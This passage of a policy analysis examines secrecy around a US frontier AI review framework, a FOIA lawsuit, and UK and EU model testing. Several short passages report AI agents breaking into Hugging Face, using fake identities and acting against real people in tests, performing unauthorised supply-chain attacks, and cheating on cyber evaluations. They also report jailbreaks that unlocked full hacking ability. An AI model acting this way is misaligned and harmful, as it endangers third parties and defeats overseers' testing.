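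Most of the evidence about particular companies predates August. Anthropic and OpenAI were subject to the June restrictions. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, according to Forlini. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed separate testing agreements in May. Meta attended the August meeting. The published attendee lists, which are incomplete, don't mention xAI.

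These earlier agreements make later releases hard to interpret. If a company says that US officials tested a model, the officials may have tested it under a CAISI agreement rather than the new framework. Anthropic also promised officials early access to some models when Commerce lifted its export controls. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, it might have been following its own policy, an official request, or both.

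Critics have had little evidence either. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article by Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Its evidence is the order against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI, which both predate the framework. They are good evidence of what a company might fear if it refused a review, but they can't show how officials have behaved since. An uneventful review would also leave no more public trace than a coerced one.

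### The reasons for secrecy and the firms that benefit

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The Daily Signal reports that defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said the document is still evolving.

The national-security argument for secrecy is strong for the classified benchmark but weaker for the framework, which reportedly contains no clear definition to exploit. Details of how the government stores models could help a thief, but officials could remove them from a published version. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that the benchmark might need to be secret but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

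The prospect that the document will change is an even weaker reason to withhold it. Agencies regularly publish drafts and ask for comments, as NIST did in November with its guidance on measuring uplift. Frequent changes arguably make publication more necessary, because a company could otherwise follow last month's version without knowing it. Officials may find it harder to revise a published text once companies and critics have taken positions on it, but a version number and a date would deal with much of that problem.

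The government has since given a more specific reason for withholding the names of trusted partners. According to Bot Mutiny, the government says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. A company could reasonably object to competitors seeing who its best customers are, and attackers might target organisations known to have an unreleased model. Neither point applies to the criteria for choosing partners, and without those criteria outsiders can't rule out favouritism. Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials approve the Republican National Committee before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. The current arrangements would make such a decision hard to detect.

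Secrecy also helps Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have seen the rules and could influence the draft and then plan around the result. A company that knows it must hand over a nearly final model and allow a month for review can prepare its launch in the meantime. A competitor that learns this only when its model is ready may lose the whole month, which is a serious disadvantage when companies release new models every few months.

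The size of the advantage depends on who was left out. The White House said it was engaging with "many more" companies than the three leading developers, and Forlini reports that a variety of smaller firms attended. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's report that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source developers. Many of those companies wouldn't need to follow the rules, because their models are open or not advanced enough to qualify. Firms approaching the frontier with a closed model have the most to lose, because they may need the framework soon but have little influence in Washington now.

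The secrecy could also defeat the government's purpose. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies may not volunteer for a review if they haven't seen the terms. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. If officials still refused to publish it, they could give the seven-page document to any developer that asked, which would remove much of the larger companies' advantage.

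## The lawsuit over the framework

On September 1, 2026, a month after officials finished the review framework, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to obtain it. The government has not released any of the framework, but the suit forced it to give legal reasons for withholding the document, some of which are much stronger than others.

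### What the group asked for

Protect Democracy says it works to stop the United States from becoming more authoritarian. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that nobody outside the administration can see how officials decide, and that the administration has already retaliated against an AI company.

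On August 7, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), it asked for the framework's full text, records of the companies that had joined or that officials had invited or considered, and records of the legal authority for the scheme. It made three matching requests about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, but asked for the terms of participation rather than a full text.

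In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy said it wanted only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", deliberately leaving out the classified benchmark and threshold. It relied on the executive order's wording and on an official's remark that the framework was unclassified. Leaving out the classified parts was sensible because judges very rarely order the release of such material.

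The requests also leave out test results and the reasons for particular decisions. A complete victory would reveal the rules for later reviews and which organisations got early access, but not why officials restricted Fable 5 or asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

### What the law allows an agency to withhold

FOIA starts from disclosure. In *Am. First Legal Found. v. U.S. Dep't of Just* (2025), the federal district court in Washington restated the basic rule that an agency must release the records someone properly requests unless they fall within one of nine exemptions. The government has invoked four of them:

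- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that came from outside the government.
- Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. These include discussions before a decision, legal advice, and confidential communications involved in the president's own decisions.

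If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. To withhold anything under most exemptions, it must also expect disclosure to cause actual harm. OSTP (2026) reports that it confirms in its response letters that it has considered this "foreseeable harm" standard. In court, an agency normally has to provide a Vaughn index, which lists what it withheld and why, so that the requester can challenge an exemption without seeing the record.

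Most exemptions allow secrecy but don't require it. Officials could declassify and publish the framework even if a judge ruled that they didn't have to. A win for the government would therefore be little evidence that the secrecy is wise.

### The argument for urgency

Agencies have 20 business days to answer an ordinary FOIA request, but many miss the deadline. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

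A requester can ask for "expedited processing", which moves their request ahead of others. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to agree. It must grant the request if the requester's main activity is informing the public and there is an urgent need to inform people about something the government is doing. Judges had twice ruled that Protect Democracy met the first condition.

ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". ONCD's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists 144 overdue requests for the third quarter of the fiscal year, April to June, when the office processed 110. At that rate, the backlog alone would take about four months to clear. But the reported backlog had fallen from 239 a quarter earlier, and ONCD was receiving only about one new request a week. The main document was also seven pages long, and officials had gone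 over the framework with companies three days before the request.

The other agencies did less. OSTP said the request had come by the wrong route, so the group resent it on August 25. In a declaration to the court, Protect Democracy (2026) said that neither the Treasury nor the Commerce bureau had acknowledged its request.

Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked a judge to order the agencies to expedite processing, finish searching by September 15, and release everything non-exempt by September 30. A 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to lapse on September 30 unless Congress extended it. A senior official had acknowledged that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that Congress could not properly debate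 an extension without knowing how the clearinghouse worked.

That is a good reason to hurry with the GOLD EAGLE records, but it has little to do with the framework. On the framework, the group argued that companies release new models every few weeks or months, so each delay lets more of them go through a review that nobody can examine.

It also submitted statements from people who said the secrecy was affecting their decisions. Arthur Rothrock, the head of Legion LegalTech, said he had no way to learn whether his competitors were trusted partners, or to apply to become one. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that check AI systems for safety, said investors can put a price on a burdensome rule but not on an unknowable one. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said legislators could not tell whether the AI standards they were considering would fit the federal ones.

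Protect Democracy chose these witnesses, and some have a stake in the result. For example, a published federal standard would create business for Bohm's companies. But the witnesses' complaints are specific, and publishing the procedures and the criteria for trusted partners would address most of them without revealing the classified threshold.

### Redacted pages, then a refusal

OSTP released the first records within two weeks of the suit. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages with nearly everything of substance redacted. They showed almost nothing except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions.

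On September 15 the parties filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request, according to Bot Mutiny. Protect Democracy no longer asked for lists of the developers in the framework or the companies in GOLD EAGLE. It still wanted the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

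ONCD answered on October 30 on behalf of all four agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld every page.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming cleared trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused even though the two sides had reached an agreement in September. The refusal did not necessarily violate that agreement. Shortly before it was reached, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that she expected to agree on "a production schedule". Such a schedule normally requires an agency to respond by a certain date but still allows it to claim exemptions.

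The index lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms, although the group had asked for them. Officials may have missed the record, or they may never have given companies written terms, in which case no lawsuit can produce them.

The government's answer on legal authority is also thin. The only record it cites is the draft order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. The draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The agencies apparently found no later document explaining which law supports either programme. Officials need little legal authority to invite companies to talk, but they would need considerably more to stop a company from serving a customer they had not cleared. Nobody outside government can see whether they claim that authority.

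Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and none appears to have followed. In most FOIA cases, the government would next defend its claims in sworn statements. A judge could then rule on the claims or ask to read the records in private.

### How well the exemptions fit

In the October letter, ONCD wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", although in August an official had called the framework unclassified.

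The official may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the document later. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a record, if a senior official directs it. The seven-page file may also contain classified passages that companies did not see.

If only some passages are classified, the government should release the rest. Its claim that it can't separate any of them is the weakest part of its response, because the leaked accounts suggest that the framework repeats some of the executive order, including the 30-day limit. Releasing sentences that are already public could hardly damage national security. But judges usually defer to the government on classification if its explanation is detailed and plausible, so Exemption 1 may still protect most of the text.

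The government's Exemption 3 claim relies on the same 2015 law that supports GOLD EAGLE. That law protects information that companies share with the government about cyber threats and defences. The framework, by contrast, is a government document that officials showed to companies. It might include some protected material, but that seems unlikely to justify withholding all seven pages.

Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order well, since the draft was unsigned and involved legal advice, but it fits the framework poorly. The deliberative process privilege protects discussion before a decision, and the White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete. The exemption also applies only to documents that stay within the government. The presidential communications privilege can cover final documents, which may be why the government invoked it. But that privilege exists so that advisers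 can speak frankly to the president, which is an odd reason to withhold instructions for AI developers.

The government's best claim is that the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which Exemption 4 can protect. But officials' decision to clear a customer is the government's own information. ONCD could probably reveal how many organisations it had cleared, and in which industries, without identifying any company's customers.

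### Rules that companies have already seen

Protect Democracy also argues that the framework can't be too sensitive to share with everyone else, because officials shared it with leading companies on August 4.

Information can generally stay secret after it is shared with selected outsiders. A manufacturer can show a design to a supplier under a confidentiality agreement and keep it a trade secret, and the government shows classified plans to contractors with security clearances. The executive order calls for nondisclosure terms, and Axios reported that officials intended to give the details only to companies in the process. The government's best reply is that sharing the details with a dozen companies that have reasons to stay quiet is much less risky than publishing them, which would also inform foreign intelligence services.

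That is a good reason to cut any details of how the government stores models. But the application steps and the criteria for trusted partners would help small developers a great deal while being of little use to a spy.

The earlier sharing also casts doubt on the claim that the records are classified. Officials can't normally show classified information to company staff who lack clearances. If companies saw the same text on August 4, either everyone who read it was cleared or it was not classified at the time. The same problem applies to the 28 messages, which officials sent to AI companies and now withhold on national-security grounds. The government may have a good explanation, but it has not given one publicly.

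Protect Democracy contrasts the secrecy around the framework with the response after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. On August 26, about six weeks after the attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the attack and why its safeguards had failed. The same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts from the AI agents involved. These reports covered a real security failure, which is arguably more sensitive than the steps of a voluntary review. Like OpenAI, the White House could choose what to leave out of anything it published.

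Jake Taylor, the founding director of CAISI, responded to the incident with an essay calling for public, standardised testing tools. According to Protect Democracy's summary, he thought trusted, independent standards were worth whatever risk disclosure carried. His proposal goes further than the lawsuit, which would leave the government's tests secret.

### Pressure outside the court

Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right backed the September letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Their political diversity makes the request harder to dismiss as hostility to Trump or to AI regulation, since people who disagree about whether the government should review models can still want to read the rules. But the White House has no legal duty to act on such a letter, and seven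 weeks later ONCD refused to release the text.

Congress has more power to obtain the framework than FOIA requesters do, because FOIA's exemptions don't give agencies a right to withhold information from Congress, and a committee can subpoena a document. The administration might still claim executive privilege. Protect Democracy said on September 1 that Congress had not seen the framework either. Individual members mostly have to rely on letters. In the best-known letters from June, House members asked for the evidence against Anthropic's models, and Senator Budd asked officials to let CAISI publish. Those letters were sent before the framework was finished.

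Officials could show the framework's text to a committee in a closed session, which would meet most of their security concerns. Legislators could then check whether the framework gives officials more power than the executive order allows, but a small developer would still not know whether to submit its next model.

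## Disclosure in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many of its results on dangerous models, but it can't force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The European Commission can demand a developer's evidence and order a model off the European market, but it must keep most of that evidence confidential. Both depend on American companies for most of the models they most want to examine, so US government decisions affect what they can learn.

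### How AISI gets models before release

AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, three months after the government founded it. That April it agreed with its American counterpart, later renamed CAISI, to run joint tests and share access to models. According to AISI, the two institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of the year.

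All of this access is voluntary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI relies on companies' goodwill because no law compels them to share a model. Companies benefit from sharing because AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, and they would rather hear about a weakness from a tester than from an attacker.

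In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, described the limits of this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. If AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could tell the developer, warn ministers and publish its findings, but the developer could still release it.

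The government has sent mixed signals about changing this. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. In December, however, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so Britain might lose access to the technology if it imposed rules alone (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026). The two positions are compatible, since ministers could hold a power to inspect and rarely use it. But a company that disliked being inspected might respond to either an inspection power or a testing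 law by keeping its best models out of Britain.

### Links to the intelligence services

AISI is a civilian body, but it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI tracks how fast models are getting better at hacking, and the NCSC and other organisations use its findings in their advice to businesses. In October, the two bodies joined the Cabinet Office in announcing new defences against AI risks in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

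MI5, the UK's domestic security service, has described the danger publicly in general terms. The Commons committee cites an October speech in which MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, spoke of rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

Britain has therefore divided the work differently from the United States, where the executive order gives the NSA director the deciding role over a classified benchmark. AISI can pass sensitive findings to intelligence agencies and still publish the rest under its own name. Outsiders can't see how much information the agencies pass to AISI, or whether intelligence about real attackers affects which tests it runs.

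### What AISI publishes and what it holds back

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and decided that the public needed to know more. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at working out why experiments had failed. Models could also complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

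In 2026 AISI published much more about individual models. Besides its report on Mythos Preview, it published evaluations of GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and several Chinese models. Some of the findings were unfavourable to developers. In September, a few weeks after OpenAI released Astra, AISI reported that the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) AISI has also disclosed problems with its own work, reporting in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

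The government has even published advice that AISI gave the prime minister. AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated November 29, and Burnham's office put it online the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

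AISI still withholds a good deal. Its trends report includes only some of the tasks it runs. Its February 2026 estimate of how fast models' hacking abilities were growing stayed internal until May. AISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers, but none of its posts on a single named model between January and late October 2026 was about biological weapons. That may be a sensible precaution, but it means readers know far more about British tests of hacking than about British tests for biological dangers.

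### A British evaluation in detail

In July AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models to measure how much time defenders have before open models catch up with restricted ones.

AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. Each model had five attempts at each task and normally ten at the simulated attack. Of the 70 tasks, 18 were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. AISI then looked for closed models that had done about as well and compared their release dates with those of the open models.

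| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. That range fits GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek's model did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier. AISI gave less weight to the network results because they came from fewer tests. Readers who disagree with that weighting can use the published results to work out a different figure. In May, CAISI had estimated DeepSeek's lag at about eight months. Readers can also see that the estimates differ partly because CAISI combined five fields, while AISI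 looked only at hacking.

AISI also reported that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could try DeepSeek's weaker model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Safeguards made little difference, as DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task but the testers got past that by asking again.

AISI left out 26 of its 96 short tasks to compare the results with older ones, though it says a check with the full set and a larger budget gave the same matches. It did little to bring out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Outsiders can examine the size of the gap fairly well, but they can't verify AISI's claim that it had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025, because that comparison relies on internal tests whose scores AISI did not include.

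### What a developer must tell the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across Europe. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This rule is crude because it measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do, but developers can apply it themselves, unlike the classified American threshold.

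A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition. It must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this, and most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

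- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

A signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a safety framework and a report on each model. The framework explains how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The model report describes the model, the company's tests and their results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale in Europe, but the company doesn't need the AI Office's approval and can release the model while officials are still reading the report.

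The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish a summary of the framework and the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company can leave out anything that would weaken its protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. The company writes the summary and initially decides whether one is needed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards already contain far more detail than such a summary requires.

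Article 78 of the EU AI Act limits what officials can disclose, because it requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code, its own investigations, and public and national security. Anyone can request documents under the EU's general access-to-documents law, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission would probably raise both objections to a request for a full model report.

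### The power to withdraw a model

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

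The Act also protects developers. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip the response period in an emergency. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with an American letter that gave almost no facts. The Commission would have to give its reasons to the developer, but the confidentiality rules would limit what everyone else could read.

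By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had used these powers to fine a developer or restrict a model. It had opened an investigation into X in January, after manipulated sexual images made with the company's Grok tool appeared on the platform. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that this investigation was under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

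The quiet start does not show that the powers are useless, because the AI Office says it prefers to begin with a "technical compliance dialogue" with a company about its methods, and to use its formal powers only if that isn't enough. A successful dialogue might lead a developer to strengthen its safeguards without the public hearing about it. But an overstretched office would also show little public activity. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

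### Access to the restricted American models

Neither Britain nor the EU had to rely entirely on Washington's account of the American models, but the British had much better access.

| Model | AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Helped attack the safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic | No early access announced |
| Mythos 5 | Tested by late July | The EU's cybersecurity agency had it by September |
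| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tested before the public release | Not specified |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not submitted before release | No access announced |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested around the time of release | The EU's cybersecurity agency had it by September |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI ran Mythos 5 through one hacking challenge 43 times with the cyber safeguards off. These were among the tests in which models acted against real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI's security team noticed the problem on July 28. AISI published an account on August 4 that named the models.

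By then, British officials knew how Fable 5's safeguards had stood up to attack before launch and had measured what Mythos 5 could do without its cyber safeguards, the two kinds of evidence needed to judge the June order against Anthropic. They were well placed to find out whether Amazon's jailbreak unlocked the model's full hacking ability. Yet AISI's list of publications up to late October includes no assessment of the jailbreak. AISI may never have received Amazon's report, or it may have preferred not to contradict an ally in public. It also had no special protection from the order.

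AISI's access was less secure by September. Jones (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and did not submit it to AISI first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more American and foreign partners access. That suggests officials had some say, but it doesn't show whether they or Anthropic decided to leave out AISI. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra at about the same time, so there was evidently no general ban on sharing strong models with Britain.

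Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did. Officials in Brussels had been negotiating for access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models. ENISA had published no results from Mythos 5 when the EU confirmed on September 10 that the agency was testing the model.

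The EU negotiated for a model five weeks after gaining the power to demand access to models for testing. It may have negotiated instead of using that power because the AI Act covers models on the European market, and Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. A model that stays in the United States, as Mythos 5.1 did at first, may be outside the Act. An American restriction can therefore remove a model from European oversight as well as from European customers.

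The AI Office should have received reports on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, because both went on sale in Europe and their developers have signed the Code. Those reports would contain Anthropic's and OpenAI's own findings, which are useful but not independent. When Commerce acted in June, the EU had no known tests of its own to compare with either side's account. Neither the British nor the Europeans could check the American claim about foreign military intelligence by testing the models alone, because they would have needed intelligence about who was trying to get the models.

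### Publication without power, or power with confidential files

AISI found a jailbreak that gave users GPT-5.6's full hacking ability, and OpenAI later published the finding in its own safety report. If such a finding is published, banks and hospitals can take the risk into account, other researchers can question the method, and rival developers can check their own models for the same weakness. AISI can help a company fix a jailbreak, but it cannot stop the company from launching the model anyway.

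The Commission could require the company to fix the problem and, if the company refused, could take the model off the European market. It would also have evidence that AISI might never see, including the company's own account of why it considered the risk acceptable. A company can't withhold that evidence and keep selling in Europe. But the public might learn little about the problem, or about whether the Commission had handled it well.

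Publication also holds the tester accountable, because other people can catch its mistakes. But a tester that depends on the goodwill of the companies that supply it has a reason to be lenient with them. AISI's reports on Astra and on its own July incident suggest that it has resisted this so far, though outsiders can't know what it chose not to publish.

The two approaches could be combined. A regulator with the Commission's powers could publish the kind of results that AISI does, with a delay for unpatched flaws, and article 78 would still let it protect trade secrets. The Commons committee wants Britain to add legal powers while protecting AISI's voluntary relationships. That may be difficult, because companies might share less with a tester whose findings could block a launch. AISI could reduce that risk by only testing models and leaving the decision to restrict them to a separate regulator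 or to ministers. Whoever made that decision would then have to explain any departure from AISI's published results.

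## Can outsiders judge whether a restriction is proportionate?

The table compares the year's four main American cases.

| | Mythos Preview (April) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | GPT-5.6 (June) | Review framework (since August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | Finding flaws in common software and writing working attacks | Diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a jailbreak | None on the record; unnamed sources cited "Mythos-like" ability | Advanced hacking ability |
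| Legal form | None, the company's own decision | Export-licence requirement in a private letter | Private request | Voluntary review under an executive order |
| Public evidence | Company and British test scores, patched flaws | Leaked letter, Anthropic's comparison with other models | OpenAI's safety reports, British and private test scores | The order, leaked accounts, an index of withheld records |
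| Classified | Nothing known, except flaws reportedly found in classified systems | Nothing known | Nothing known | The benchmark and, the government has claimed since October, the framework |
| Withheld without classification | Details of unpatched flaws | Amazon's report, CAISI's assessment, detailed terms Anthropic accepted | CAISI's results, partners' names, how officials chose them | Any criteria for choosing trusted partners |
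| Duration and reason for ending | Open-ended; Anthropic widened access in stages | 18 days; Lutnick cited safeguards and a new evaluation | 13 days; officials gave no reason | Still running |

Hacking was the main worry in all four cases, and the public evidence for it came mostly from the companies and British testers. The US government published no evidence of its own to justify either June restriction.

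Classification explains little of the missing information. No official has said that the order to Anthropic or the request to OpenAI was based on secret intelligence, and the unpublished test results belong to a body whose job is unclassified work. The framework is a partial exception, though the government did not claim it was classified until after Protect Democracy sued.

The order to Anthropic was the harshest measure, but lawyers can examine its text. The request to OpenAI left almost no record of the government's reasons. Mythos Preview is the best documented case, partly because Anthropic had its own reasons to publicise what the model could do.

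Both June restrictions ended within three weeks, which might mean officials got the fix they needed or never had much reason to act. These patterns also come from a few months under one administration, whose earlier policy was a poor guide to its later behaviour. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind Biden-era export controls on AI because they "would have stifled American innovation".

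### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation shows which of the missing facts matter most. A restriction is worth its cost if

p × m × e × H > C

where

- p is the chance of serious misuse during the period the restriction covers
- m is the share of that risk that the model adds over other available tools
- e is the share of the added risk that the restriction prevents
- H is the harm that serious misuse would do
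- C is the cost of the restriction, including attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model's help.

The following figures are invented. Suppose p is 5%, e is 80%, H is $10 billion and C is $100 million. The expected harm from misuse is 5% of $10 billion, or $500 million. If the model accounted for all of that expected harm, the restriction would prevent 80% of it, or $400 million. Since the restriction costs $100 million, it breaks even when the model accounts for a quarter of the expected harm (m = 25%).

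| Share of risk the model adds (m) | Expected harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 million | −$96 million |
| 10% | $40 million | −$60 million |
| 25% | $100 million | 0 |
| 60% | $240 million | $140 million |

The June dispute between Anthropic and the government was mostly about the size of m. Anthropic's comparison with other models implied that m was close to zero. If m were 1%, a successful attack would have to cause $250 billion in damage for the restriction to break even.

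Officials may have feared instead that the same jailbreak would give users access to the underlying model's full ability, which could make m large. Testing it on much harder tasks would distinguish between the two possibilities.

If anyone ran that test, the results are not public. Amazon's report and CAISI's assessment, the two documents most likely to help, are not public either. Outsiders can therefore see what the two sides disagreed about but cannot tell who was right.

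Outsiders can judge a little better with GPT-5.6, because published scores compare it with an older model and suggest that m was near zero for the weakest version. But the scores don't measure m directly, and nobody knows how much a higher score on an undefended network adds to the risk for a defended one.

### The other terms

The order to Anthropic looks weaker when e is taken into account. As written, it restricted only foreigners, so it might have done little to stop a foreign agent posing as an American. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which raised e to nearly 100% but also raised C, because American defenders lost the models too.

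Export controls would achieve even less against a model that anyone can download. In the invented example, if e fell from 80% to 20%, the restriction would break even only if the model accounted for all of the risk. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

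An unexplained order can also do harm after it ends. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer warn that "arbitrary, unexplained" export controls will make companies release new models more slowly. Rasser adds that each unpredictable interruption pushes customers and foreign governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. If those customers don't come back, the loss continues long after day 18. Neither effect has a reliable estimate, and both sources wanted a more predictable policy, but their argument that unexplained orders do lasting harm is convincing. Publishing the reasons for an order would therefore reduce that harm.

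The estimate of p must cover the same period as the restriction. A 5% chance of serious misuse in a year is only about a 0.25% chance in 18 days. Even if the model accounted for all of that risk, restricting it for 18 days would be worth only about $20 million. A short restriction can still be worth more than that if the company uses the time to fix its safeguards, because the benefit of the fix continues after access returns. The value of this restriction therefore depends a good deal on whether Anthropic's new classifier, which blocks the reported technique, also made Fable 5 safer against other techniques.

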